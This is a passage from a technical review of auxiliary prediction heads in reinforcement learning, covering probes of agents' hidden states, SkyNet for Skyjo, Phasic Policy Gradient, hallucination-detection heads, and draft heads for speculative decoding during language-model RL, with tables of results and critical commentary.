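The second row is the zero-signal control, which tests whether attaching a head helps regardless of what it predicts. Here a head with nothing relevant to learn brought no improvement. But the control is rough because it rests on three runs with a very wide spread, and the five-run average for the same counter without a head was 0.72 rather than 0.50. It can rule out a large benefit from a meaningless loss, but not a modest one.

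The third row matters most for judging the head because it shows that most of the improvement came from the extra observations, which the agent could use without any prediction loss. Without this row, the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.93 would have seemed due to the head.

The head itself added 0.03 to the reward, less than the spread between runs. It added 0.09 to the probe gap, several times the spread, so the hidden state almost certainly became more decodable. This made little difference to the reward on streams of 4 to 32 symbols, the lengths used in training. On streams of 65 to 128 symbols, the head raised the reward from 0.61 ± 0.03 to 0.80 ± 0.14. Perhaps a rough count is good enough for short streams, and its errors matter only on long ones. The large spread with the head suggests that some runs gained much more than others, and the comparison covers only one counter.

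### Hidden cards in Skyjo

An agent with a good memory can work out the true state of the counters exactly, but in a card game its hidden state can usually contain at most a good estimate. SkyNet is an agent for Skyjo, a game in which each player has a grid of mostly face-down cards and tries to finish with the lowest total. Players don't know the values of any face-down cards, including their own.

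SkyNet adds two prediction heads to MuZero, the planning agent also used in the Sokoban experiments. One predicts who will win, and the other predicts the players' final ranks. SkyNet also adds ego conditioning, which combines the hidden state with learned vectors that represent whose perspective to take, whose turn it is and how many players there are. This lets it forecast the outcome of the same position from each player's perspective.

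SkyNet's policy head, like MuZero's, is trained to match the move probabilities produced by the agent's search, rather than by a policy gradient. A change in the hidden state can therefore affect play through both the policy head and the search. SkyNet learned from games against itself and a series of simple programmed opponents.

To find out what the heads had changed, the designers trained linear probes on frozen hidden states from 44,179 decision steps in 150 games. They compared ordinary MuZero with SkyNet's hidden state before and after ego conditioning. The targets were numbers, such as the total value of a player's face-down cards, so they scored the probes by R-squared:

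$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is the true value, *ŷ* the probe's prediction and *ȳ* the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that on new data scores below 0.

Only the hidden state after ego conditioning had positive R-squared scores on both hidden-card targets, 0.076 for the player's own face-down total and 0.168 for the opponent's. Both scores are weak. If always guessing the average were typically off by 10 points, the probes would be off by about 9.6 points for the player's own cards and 9.1 for the opponent's. By comparison, the probe for the number of face-down cards, which anyone can see, scored 0.845.

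Even these small values may not reflect knowledge of the hidden cards. Most Skyjo cards have positive values, so a player with ten face-down cards usually has a higher face-down total than a player with two. A predictor given only the number of face-down cards, which is visible, might match or beat the probe, but SkyNet's evaluation doesn't include one. The evaluation also covers only 150 games, and successive steps in a game resemble each other, so its 44,179 steps provide far less evidence than the same number of independent positions would.

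*IRumAI* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind for Indian Rummy. A linear probe on the agent's trunk predicted which cards the opponent held with an AUROC of 0.744, just 3.4 percentage points better than card counting. The probe's 13 top-ranked cards included 47.2% of the opponent's hand, 9.9 percentage points more than with counting. The counting baseline gives equal probability to every card not known to be elsewhere, so it ignores which cards the opponent has openly picked up. Some of the probe's lead may come simply from information about those pickups stored in the trunk.

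Ego conditioning adds vectors that identify the players and contain nothing about the cards, so any card information the probe recovered afterwards must already have been in SkyNet's hidden state, in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. A probe for "my face-down total" may only need an input that identifies the player. A fair comparison would have given the same player information to the probe on ordinary MuZero's hidden state.

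### Did SkyNet play better?

It did, after a slow start. The designers played 1,000 games between SkyNet and ordinary MuZero at each of five points in training.

| Training iteration | Games won by SkyNet |
|---|---|
| 125 | 36.0% |
| 250 | 42.2% |
| 500 | 66.8% |
| 750 | 74.2% |
| 1,000 | 75.3% |

SkyNet won an average of 72.0% of its games against the programmed opponents, while ordinary MuZero won 46.6%. The designers attribute SkyNet's weak start to its new losses competing with MuZero's original ones while data was scarce. Earlier runs with an eighth as many self-play games per iteration were unstable for both agents, especially SkyNet.

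The reported p-value for the final match is below 10⁻⁵⁰. This is overwhelming evidence that one trained network was better than the other, but little evidence of how often the method would help if both agents were retrained. In the counter experiments, runs with identical settings sometimes differed in reward by more than the average effect of the label-free head.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement the heads caused, since SkyNet gained ego conditioning at the same time. When the designers switched off the conditioning in a trained SkyNet, the complete version won 81.1% of 1,000 games against the reduced one. This is good evidence that the trained agent relied on ego conditioning, but it doesn't measure how much the conditioning or the heads contributed to learning, because a network usually plays worse without an input it trained with. Separating their effects would require training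 one agent with only the heads and another with only the conditioning, which the designers leave for future work.

MuZero's value head already estimates how well a player will do, which requires much of the same information as forecasting the winner. The new heads may still have helped by giving the trunk a forecast for every player to learn from. The winner head's loss fell from about 1.16 to below 0.02. If this is an ordinary unweighted cross-entropy, the head gave the eventual winner a probability of about 98% on typical training positions. That seems too certain for many early positions in a game with hidden cards and random draws, so the head may have partly memorised the games it trained on.

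### Decodable state and good play

Encoding more of the true state in the hidden state helps an agent only if the missing information was limiting its performance. Allchin separates two kinds of failure. In a perception gap, a linear probe can't recover the true state from the agent's hidden state, although the network could have represented it. In a planning gap, the hidden state contains the true state, but the agent still plays poorly.

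Reward doesn't distinguish the two failures. Agents earned nearly the same reward on two of Allchin's tasks, but the probe gap was 0.03 on one and 0.65 on the other. A true-state head could help with the task whose automaton was recovered from a barcode checksum. It would add little on the other task, whose automaton accepts any stream that ends in 1, 0, 1. Its state depends only on the last few symbols, so an agent that remembers them has all the information it needs, but it still has to learn when to use its turns. Among the 153 random automata, perception gaps were the more common failure. But even where the probe could recover most of the achievable state, about half of the agents earned less than 85% of the optimum.

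Where a head did make the agent encode the automaton's state, there is evidence that the policy used it. Allchin edited the hidden states of seven such agents so that the probe would decode a different automaton state, then checked whether the agent switched to the correct symbol for that state. The agents switched in 32% to 68% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. The true-state head therefore changed something the policy depends on. No experiment has yet established this for the hidden-card information in SkyNet.

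The relation is looser in a language model, where much of the state is decodable from the start. Allchin tried the *k* = 7 counter, with streams of eight symbols, on Qwen2.5-3B. Before any training on the task, a linear probe identified the remainder with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where guessing would give at most 0.20, but the model's reward was only 0.21 of the optimum. He then trained the model by PPO on the task reward alone. In one run, two versions saved 15 iterations apart earned 0.96 and 0.86, with probe accuracies of 1.00 and 0.46. In another run, the reward collapsed to 0.06 while the probe's accuracy was still 0.78. With a pretrained model, the probe's accuracy therefore has to be compared with its accuracy before training, and even a large change in it may have little to do with reward.

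An agent can also play optimally with a hidden state that poorly matches the true one. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, used tasks small enough to compute the ideal belief state. They compared a recurrent agent trained only on reward with one whose memory was trained only to predict observations and rewards. The policy loss did not reach the second agent's memory, as in the blocked agents of Zheng and colleagues.

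Kuo and colleagues' test is stricter than an ordinary probe because it maps in both directions. One network translates the agent's hidden state into the ideal belief state, and another translates the belief state back. The first translation fails if the agent has lost information it needs. The second fails if the agent stores details of the past that no longer matter, which an ordinary probe would not detect. The researchers also checked whether the translated states led to equally good decisions.

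In a simple game with two slot machines, both agents learned to play almost optimally. The predictive agent's hidden state was much closer to the ideal, which didn't visibly improve its play there but seemed to help in a harder game with eleven machines. In that game, one of the first ten machines paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the size of its payout identified the machine that paid 5. To play well, an agent had to accept the eleventh machine's low payout first and then use it to choose the right machine. The predictive agent learned to do this, while the agent trained on reward alone struggled.

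But the two agents differed in more than their predictions. The predictive agent's memory was also trained with a penalty that favours compact representations, and it received no gradient from the policy. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of these differences, and adding a prediction head to an ordinary agent might have less effect.

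## Phasic Policy Gradient: new features with the policy held in place

The heads in the counter and card-game experiments changed both how the agents played and what their hidden states encoded. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) comes closest to changing only the hidden states. It trains the trunk through a value head while a penalty keeps the action probabilities near their old values.

Cobbe and colleagues designed Phasic Policy Gradient to address drawbacks of both shared and separate policy and value networks. With a shared trunk, the policy and value gradients can interfere, and both losses have to train on the same data for the same number of passes. Separate networks avoid these problems but share no features. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, PPO did much worse with separate networks than with a shared one.

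### Two alternating phases

PPG has separate policy and value networks. The value network supplies the value estimates for the policy gradient. The policy network also has an auxiliary value head, which shares everything with the policy except the final linear layer. PPG uses this head's predictions only to train the shared trunk.

1. In the **policy phase**, the agent plays 256 copies of the game for 256 steps each and makes one pass over the data with ordinary PPO updates. The value network trains on the same data. This happens 32 times.
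2. The trainer then records the current policy's action probabilities for every state from those 32 rounds, about 2.1 million in all.
3. In the **auxiliary phase**, the policy network makes six passes over the stored states, training on the joint loss below. The value network gets extra training too.

$$L^{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\pi(s) - \hat{V}(s))^2\big] + \beta_{\text{clone}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\Big]$$

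The first term is the auxiliary value head's error against targets kept fixed from the policy phase. The second is the KL divergence from the recorded policy to the current one. Its weight, β, controls the trade-off between improving the value prediction and preserving the policy. Cobbe and colleagues set it to 1.

Phasic Policy Gradient uses settings that give the policy network 256 updates in a policy phase and 3,072 in an auxiliary phase, so without the KL term the policy would have many chances to drift. The term corrects drift only after it has begun, because the current and old policies are identical at the start of the auxiliary phase. The KL term's gradient is therefore zero, and the first update follows the value loss alone.

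### Directions that the policy head ignores

It may seem odd that a trunk can learn much while the policy it feeds stays the same. This is possible because a linear policy head responds to only a few directions of the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state *h* has *d* units, and the policy head has a weight vector *w* for each of *A* actions. It computes a logit for each action and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between them. A change δ in the hidden state therefore leaves every probability the same if it shifts all the logits equally:

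$$w_1^\top \delta = w_2^\top \delta = \dots = w_A^\top \delta$$

These are *A* − 1 linear equations in *d* unknowns, so their solution space has at least *d* − (*A* − 1) dimensions. Procgen has 15 actions, so if the policy head reads 256 units, at least 242 independent directions have no effect on the action probabilities, and a value head can read information from any of them.

In an example with two hidden units and two actions, the first action's logit is *h*₁ + *h*₂, the second's is −*h*₂, and the value head outputs *h*₁. Raising *h*₁ by 2 and lowering *h*₂ by 1 adds 1 to both logits, so this is the only direction in which the hidden state can move without changing the policy. The hidden state starts at (1, 0), and the correct value is 2.

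| Hidden state | Logits | Probability of the first action | Predicted value | Joint loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), at the start | 1 and 0 | 73% | 1 | 0.50 |
| (2, 0), following the value loss alone | 2 and 0 | 88% | 2 | 0.08 |
| (2, −0.5), moving in the free direction | 1.5 and 0.5 | 73% | 2 | 0 |

An ordinary attached head pushes the hidden state towards the one in the second row. The KL term makes the third row better, because that row gives the same prediction without changing the policy.

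The new information doesn't help the policy at first, because PPG keeps the policy head from responding to it. The benefit comes in the next policy phase, when the policy gradient can change the head's weights to use the new features, which lets the policy improve faster.

The count of free directions is based on the policy head alone, and the trunk may not be able to use them all. For instance, if the trunk's last layer can't output negative numbers, it can't produce the state (2, −0.5).

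### Where the policy can still change

The KL term is a penalty, so the policy can still change if that reduces the value error enough. The penalty is averaged over states, so a large change in a few states can add as little to it as a tiny change in all of them. Because it also weights each action by its old probability, it only lightly penalizes increases in the probability of actions that used to be rare. If an action's probability rises from 0.1% to 1% and the others shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 0.007, but the agent takes that action ten times as often. This could matter a great deal if the action is dangerous.

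The penalty applies only to the stored states, a large sample of the agent's recent play. The same parameters also compute the policy for situations the agent has not met lately, which the penalty does not cover. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a report on the NeurIPS 2020 Procgen competition, contains a hint that this matters. The two teams that did best on new levels both used variants of PPG. One of them shifted the stored images and covered parts of them with coloured patches during the auxiliary phase, and found that it had to leave a good share of the images unaltered to keep the policy stable. A likely reason is that a sample of only altered images would not have let the penalty protect the policy on normal ones.

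Recurrent agents are harder to protect because their hidden state is also an input to the next step. Suppose the recurrent layer in the two-unit example swaps the units between steps. The original state (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), which gives the first action a probability of 88%. The altered state (2, −0.5) becomes (−0.5, 2), which gives it a probability of 97%. The change therefore alters the policy one step later, even though it had no effect on the policy when it was made. A trainer could compute the penalty over whole sequences, but this would miss effects that appear after the sampled sequences end. Cobbe and colleagues avoided the problem by using agents without recurrence, so PPG's results don't show how well the method would work on recurrent agents such as OpenAI Five.

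### Results on Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues compared PPG with a carefully tuned version of PPO over 100 million steps per game, with three runs each. PPG needed substantially less experience than PPO to learn in nearly every game.

Two ablations suggest that the features in the policy's trunk account for much of this benefit. PPG also trains its value network more, which could help by making the policy gradient less noisy. But PPG did only slightly worse when the value network was not trained in the auxiliary phase and was trained more in the policy phase instead. PPG's policy network learns from values only through the joint loss, and PPO's failure with separate networks shows how poorly an agent can perform when its policy network doesn't learn from values at all. More passes in the auxiliary phase generally helped, up to about six.

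In the single-network variant, the policy and value heads share one trunk. A stop-gradient detaches the value head during the policy phase, and its gradient flows into the whole network during the auxiliary phase. This variant did almost as well as the full version, which shows that the two phases matter more than the second network. It took about as long to train as PPO, whereas Cobbe and colleagues report that two networks take roughly twice as long. They had worried that the value head would learn poorly while detached, but it apparently caught up during the auxiliary phases.

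*Phasic Policy Gradient* varied the number of policy rounds between auxiliary phases from 2 to 32 and found that performance suffered when the phases came too often. It conjectured that each auxiliary phase interferes with the policy's training, which would mean that the KL term does not hold the policy perfectly still. But an auxiliary phase after 2 rounds has only a sixteenth as much data as one after 32, so the experiment changed both how often the phases came and how much data each one used. *PPG Reloaded* (2023) studied the question on all 16 games and found that frequent auxiliary training works just as well if the data stays equally varied and the constraint on the policy equally strong. It concludes that those two factors are what matter in PPG, rather than rare auxiliary phases or heavy reuse of data for value training.

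That finding is also the best available evidence that the KL term is important, since Cobbe and colleagues never varied β or removed the term from the joint loss. Their only experiment on a KL penalty was in the policy phase, where a fixed penalty worked about as well as the clipping PPO normally uses to limit its updates. They also did not report how much the action probabilities changed during an auxiliary phase. The results show that PPG learns quickly, but it is unclear how closely it meets the goal of changing the hidden state without changing the policy.

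### What the policy and the value function each need

Features learned during the auxiliary phase can harm the policy later, even if the policy stays the same during that phase. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates this with two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. Both levels start with scenes where the agent should move right, but a trained agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. Because later rewards are discounted, the shorter level has a higher value at the start. The agent can't see how long a level is, so a value head can predict the difference in value only by memorising details such as the background colour. If the value loss trains the trunk to encode those details, the policy may come to depend on them and fail on new levels.

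The KL term does not protect against this. It compares the new policy with the old one on training levels, where the two can agree perfectly, and the next policy phase can use any features the value loss has added.

Raileanu and Fergus's DAAC agent keeps the value function in a separate network and gives the policy network a head that predicts the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's average. The advantage depends less on the length of the level than the value does. Their second agent, IDAAC, adds a loss that makes it harder to tell from the hidden state which of two moments in an episode came first. They trained on 200 levels of each game and scored the agents relative to PPO, whose score is set to 100 on both training and new levels.

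| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG was best on the levels it had trained on, although the paper's text claims that the new agents led there too. On unseen levels the order reversed, as one would expect if PPG's trunk had learned some details of particular levels from the value loss. The agents also differ in other ways, so the ablations are more direct evidence. On four games, DAAC generalised worse when its policy network predicted values instead of advantages. PPO with an added advantage head also generalised worse than DAAC, presumably because value gradients still reached its trunk.

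*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measures what the policy network (the "actor") and the value network (the "critic") each encode when they no longer share a trunk. In one example, an agent inspecting parts on an assembly line only needs to know whether the current part is good or defective to act well, but it needs to know how many parts are left to predict its reward. The smallest representation that lets the critic predict perfectly doesn't contain enough information to choose the right action.

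The table shows how replacing PPO's shared trunk with separate ones changed the estimated mutual information between the hidden states and four quantities on Procgen.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| future reward | +37% | +41% |
| the action taken between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| whether two states are successive | −96% | +324% |

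The actor kept the information that distinguishes actions but lost almost all the information that links one moment to the next, while the critic did the opposite. Mutual information estimates are unreliable for large vectors, but the same pattern appeared in both PPG and a closely related algorithm.

The increase in the second row is surprising because nothing trained the actor's separate trunk to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues trace it to the critic's estimates. These determine which actions PPO reinforces, and they led the agent into situations where observations contained more information about future reward. The actor extracted about the same share of that information as before. PPG's separate value network could affect its policy in the same way. In these experiments, the influence generally made the agent worse.

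The study also helps explain when PPG's auxiliary training is worthwhile. Extra updates mainly increased the information the actor encoded about individual levels. The actor encoded more about future reward, and performed better, only when the updates used large and varied batches. Predicting the environment's dynamics likewise helped PPG but not PPO, which trains on smaller batches. Garcin and colleagues suggest that whether the features of the actor's trunk hold across levels matters more than what the trunk learns to predict.

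The studies conflict on whether PPO does better with separate networks or a shared one. Garcin and colleagues found that it did better with separate networks, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters, but Cobbe and colleagues found that separate networks did much worse. Garcin and colleagues trained on a limited set of levels and Cobbe and colleagues on the full range, but it isn't clear that this explains the difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, still presents sharing as a trade-off, since it saves computation but can let one objective dominate the features.

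### Inspection heads under the same constraint

No published reinforcement learning agent seems to have used a head meant for inspection to train the trunk while a KL term held the policy in place. Cobbe and colleagues note that their joint loss could include any auxiliary objective, but they used only the value error and left others to future work. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) added a head that generates explanations in English, which a person could read, but the head was meant to improve what the agent learned, so the policy was supposed to change.

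The L-shaped room would be a natural place to try it. Without a stop-gradient, the question decoder there learned to name shapes almost perfectly, but Das and colleagues could judge the effect on the policy only by the reward. With a KL term, the decoder might reach a similar accuracy while the agent explored as before. That would show that the trunk can learn to store shapes without disturbing the policy, but not what the agent had stored beforehand. If the new information lay in directions that don't affect the policy head's output, it couldn't explain the agent's choices either.

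The closest existing work is on language models, outside reinforcement learning. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained linear heads to detect when a model invents a name, date or citation. They also trained LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights) in the layers below the head to improve detection, and penalised the KL divergence from the original model's word probabilities. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the altered model's answers to the original's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

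| Head | Detection (AUROC) | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, model unchanged | 0.854 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| With adapters, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| With adapters, KL weight 0.01 | 0.894 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% |
| With adapters, KL weight 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% |
| With adapters, ordinary text-prediction loss, weight 0.5 | 0.888 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% |

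At a weight of 0.5, which counts the detection loss and the KL term equally, the head kept 90% of the improvement in detection, and the model's answers were as good as before. Obeso and colleagues measured the KL divergence on a separate set of prompts, so the penalty also worked outside its training data. A language model chooses among far more tokens than its hidden state has units, so counting directions doesn't guarantee that any are free. The constraint can evidently work well even when no direction is entirely free, though the probabilities change slightly.

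The probabilities themselves are worth checking because a test score can stay the same or improve while the model's behavior shifts. The model in the last row did best on MMLU, yet its KL divergence was 13 times that of the model with the strong KL penalty.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), from a different group, also combines adapters with a KL term. Both use the adapters to build a better detector rather than to describe the original model, and the adapters can change the model being monitored. With weak regularisation and the head on the last layer, Obeso and colleagues noticed in a few examples that the model had become more cautious. In one, it gave a wrong referee's name, as the original model had, but added that it could not confirm the name.

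## Draft heads on language models during reinforcement learning

Obeso and colleagues added their detection heads to language models that had already finished training. Many language models have a different prediction head during reinforcement learning, called a draft head, which guesses the next few tokens (words or parts of words). Its purpose during this training is to speed up text generation.

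Here the language model is the policy and each token is an action. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and a policy gradient makes the better answers more likely. *GrowMTP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing these answers, called rollouts, typically takes 70–90% of the time in a training step. Writing them is slow because the model normally needs a full pass through its network for every token.

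### Drafting and verifying

A draft head is small, often a single layer, so its predictions take little compute. The language model can then check several of them in one pass. This procedure is called speculative decoding, and each cycle has four steps.

1. The head takes the model's hidden state and the latest token and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program samples one, and the head continues from its own output until it has drafted *K* tokens.
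2. The model processes all *K* drafts in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities at each position.
3. The program goes through the drafts in order, accepts or rejects each one at random by the rule below, and stops at the first rejection.
4. It replaces the rejected token with one that the head had underrated. If it accepted every draft, it samples one extra token from the model's own probabilities.

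With *p* for the model's probability of a token *x* and *q* for the head's, the rule is

$$P(\text{accept } x) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right), \qquad P(\text{replace with } x) \propto \max\big(0,\; p(x) - q(x)\big)$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The model gives A 70% and B 30%, while the head gives them 90% and 10%. The head proposes A too often, so the program accepts a proposed A only 0.7/0.9 of the time, about 78%, and always accepts a proposed B. Accepted A's make up 70% of all outcomes and accepted B's 10%. In the remaining 20%, the program rejects an A and replaces it with B, the only token that the head underrated. B therefore appears 30% of the time, just as it would if the model wrote alone. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) proves that this method preserves the model's probabilities for any two distributions,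 so a poor head only wastes time.

In this example the program accepts 80% of the drafts, which is the overlap between the two distributions, the sum of min(*p*, *q*) over all tokens. If acceptance is 0.8 at each of three positions, the expected number of tokens per cycle is

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 \approx 2.95$$

The 1 counts the replacement or extra token that every cycle produces. The later terms shrink because a draft counts only if the program has accepted all the drafts before it. With three drafts, a cycle can yield at most four tokens.

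OpenAI Five's item-buying script showed that a detached head can change an agent's behavior through its output. A detached draft head also helps generate a language model's tokens, but the acceptance rule keeps it from changing their probabilities.

Developers commonly attach the draft head before reinforcement learning. During pretraining, when the model learns to predict existing text, the head's loss also trains the trunk. In an experiment in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), adding a draft head raised a model's benchmark scores by about 2.4% on average. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model pretrained with a draft loss of weight 0.3, later lowered to 0.1. When its developers added more heads, keeping the main model frozen throughout training produced worse heads than training the heads and model together.

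### Learning from recorded rollouts

GrowMTP trains the draft head during reinforcement learning but stops the head's gradient from reaching the rest of the model. Every drafting cycle already produces the head's training data: the hidden state at the start, the drafted tokens and the model's own probabilities at each position. The trainer records this data, but saves memory by keeping probabilities for only the 64 most probable tokens at each position. After the rollouts, it feeds the same drafts back through the head and compares the head's probabilities with the model's.

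The usual loss for a draft head is cross-entropy, which scores each position separately. GrowMTP instead uses an estimate of how many drafts the program will accept. With α for the overlap at each position and three drafts, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big(\alpha_1 + \alpha_1\alpha_2 + \alpha_1\alpha_2\alpha_3\big)$$

The first overlap appears in all three terms and the third in only one. When every overlap is 0.8, a small increase in the first raises the sum almost four times as much as the same increase in the third. The loss leaves out the positions after a rejected draft token, because they continued from a token that never became part of the answer.

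The head and the policy share an optimiser but have separate learning rates, 10⁻⁴ for a pretrained head and 10⁻⁶ for the policy. Training also clips gradients, so the head can still shrink the policy's updates if clipping uses their combined gradient norm.

### Frozen, attached and detached heads compared

He and colleagues compared four treatments on Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model with a pretrained draft head. They ran each treatment for 200 steps on mathematics problems and, in a separate run, for 200 steps on programming problems, with three drafts per cycle. The table gives tokens per cycle over the last ten training steps, the speed of a whole training step relative to training with the frozen head, and the percentage of held-out problems solved. AMC23 and AIME25 are mathematics competitions, scored by average accuracy, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test that allows four attempts.

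| Draft head | Tokens per cycle, mathematics | Tokens per cycle, code | Step speed, mathematics | AMC23 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2.65 | 2.59 | 1.00 | 80.5 | 46.7 | 67.4 |
| Attached, cross-entropy | 3.99 | 3.42 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detached, cross-entropy | 3.18 | 3.06 | 1.09 | 84.7 | 52.5 | 66.0 |
| Detached, acceptance loss | 3.22 | 3.11 | 1.20 | 85.8 | 51.5 | 66.5 |

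The attached head makes by far the best predictions, but the models trained with it scored zero on all six of He and colleagues' held-out tests, three in each subject. Models trained with either detached loss did about as well as those with the frozen head.

The detached runs score a few points higher in mathematics, but this is probably chance. He and colleagues also trained a second model, MiMo-7B-SFT, with four different detached losses and one draft per cycle. None of the four losses sends a gradient to the policy, yet the scores on AIME25, which has 30 questions, ranged from 36.9% to 44.6%. Differences of five points between runs therefore mean little on this test, but this variation is too small to explain a drop from 46.7% to zero.

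In mathematics, the acceptance loss adds only 0.04 tokens per cycle over detached cross-entropy. It also saves 46 seconds per step, but 33 of those fall outside the rollouts, so most of the saving comes from faster updates. The cross-entropy run probably trained the head at every position of the finished answers, as is standard, which added about 30 seconds to each update in another experiment. Most of the gain in tokens per cycle comes from updating the head at all, and detaching the head keeps the model usable.

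### Why a worse policy is easier to predict

A draft head predicts text that its own model writes, so its accuracy can rise because the head has improved or because the text has become easier to predict. If the acceptance rate is the same at all three draft positions, a yield of 3.99 tokens out of a possible 4 requires a rate of about 99.8%. The corresponding rates are about 73% for the frozen head and 86% for the head trained with the acceptance loss.

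A model working on a problem often has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, which limits how well a small head can match its probabilities. The head can match them almost perfectly if the model instead repeats one phrase regardless of the problem. The collapsed models may have been writing such repetitive text, but He and colleagues give no samples of the models' answers and no measure of how varied they were.

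Work on other models supports the explanation. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied draft heads during reinforcement learning on several Qwen models and measured the policy's entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens. Under a simpler acceptance rule, where the head always proposes its most probable token, acceptance can't exceed the model's highest token probability. That limit is 50% if the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and nearly 100% if it always writes the same one. The rule min(1, *p*/*q*) has no such limit, but with heads trained on the usual losses, acceptance still fell as entropy rose.

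The timings suggest that the collapsed models' answers also became longer in mathematics and shorter on code, since longer answers take more time both to write and to train on. In mathematics, the rollouts took 4% longer than with the frozen head, although each cycle yielded more tokens by the end, and the rest of the step took 271 seconds instead of 197. On code, the rollouts took about half as long, and the rest of the step fell from 278 seconds to 154. A faster training step, like a high acceptance rate, is therefore not a reliable sign that the model is healthy.

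The source of the labels may explain why the attached head is harmless in pretraining but destructive in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, people wrote the text, and the model can't make it easier to predict. During reinforcement learning, the labels come from the model's own answers, so if the policy drifts towards monotonous text, the draft loss falls and doesn't correct the drift. The hidden states that collapsed to a constant under self-prediction had the same problem, because the network also produced its own targets. The draft loss doesn't directly reward monotony, because no gradient passes through the sampling of tokens, so something else has to start the drift.

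In GrowMTP, the draft head has no output layer of its own and uses the model's, which is the policy head. An attached draft loss can therefore change the policy head's weights as well as the hidden state, unless the trainer also blocks updates to those weights. UNREAL's auxiliary losses could change only the trunk.

### A draft head trained from scratch

Qwen3-4B has no draft head, so He and colleagues gave it one with random weights and trained it during 500 steps of reinforcement learning, with five drafts per cycle. On mathematics, the yield rose from the minimum of 1.00 token per cycle to 2.91. Rollouts were on average 2.13 times as fast as without a head, and whole training steps were 1.60 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because the head speeds up only the generation of rollouts, not the other 200 seconds or so of each step. On code, the yield reached 2.64 tokens. Both runs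 were slower at first than the runs without a head, but they became faster within 30 steps. Their held-out scores stayed within 2.3 points of the scores without a head.

Training the same head beforehand, on rollouts generated for the purpose, gave an almost identical yield of 2.92. This approach took 555 GPU-hours in total, compared with 503 for GrowMTP and 804 for reinforcement learning without a head. Most of the saving comes from having a draft head, and training it during the run saves a further 52 GPU-hours.

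The trained heads were specialised. When He and colleagues froze them and tested them on new problems, the mathematics head averaged 2.32 tokens per cycle on mathematics but 1.45 on code, while the code head averaged 2.20 on code and 1.75 on mathematics. Such a head is good enough for the run that produced it, but a model that serves many kinds of users needs a head with broader training.

It is less clear whether a head that already works well needs further training during reinforcement learning. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *MTP-RL* that the yield degrades rapidly, and propose updating the head in line with the policy. Li and colleagues saw acceptance fall by 1.2% at the first draft position and 3.5% at the third, and attribute most of this to changes in entropy rather than to the head falling behind the policy. When they trained the head before reinforcement learning with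 a loss based on the same overlap, acceptance stayed steady without further updates. The frozen head in the GrowMTP comparison had no such preparation, so its result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues.

The speed gains also depend on the hardware, because checking several drafts at once takes extra computation. He and colleagues used H800 processors. The *Guide to Using MTP in SFT/RL Training and Inference* for verl, an open-source training framework, reports that rollout throughput for a 7-billion-parameter model fell by about half when a draft head was used on the much less powerful H20.

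### An attached head at a known weight

He et al. don't give the weight of the draft loss they used with the attached head. In *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration*, Wang, Chai et al. (2026) used a weight of 0.1 to train two models for 200 steps with two policy gradient methods, DAPO and GSPO. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on six mathematics tests.

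| Draft head | MiMo-7B-RL, DAPO | MiMo-7B-RL, GSPO | GLM-4.5-Air, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached | 58.9 | 57.8 | 65.9 |
| Attached, cross-entropy | 47.7 | 41.0 | 54.8 |
| Attached, reward-based loss | 57.4 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| Attached, adaptive weight | 61.7 | 60.1 | 67.6 |

The six scores in the paper average 41.0, although the paper prints the average as 50.0. An attached cross-entropy loss did serious but uneven damage in all three settings, though none of the models collapsed completely. With DAPO, MiMo's accuracy fell from 45.3% to 16.1% on the AIME24 competition, but only from 90.0% to 83.2% on MATH.

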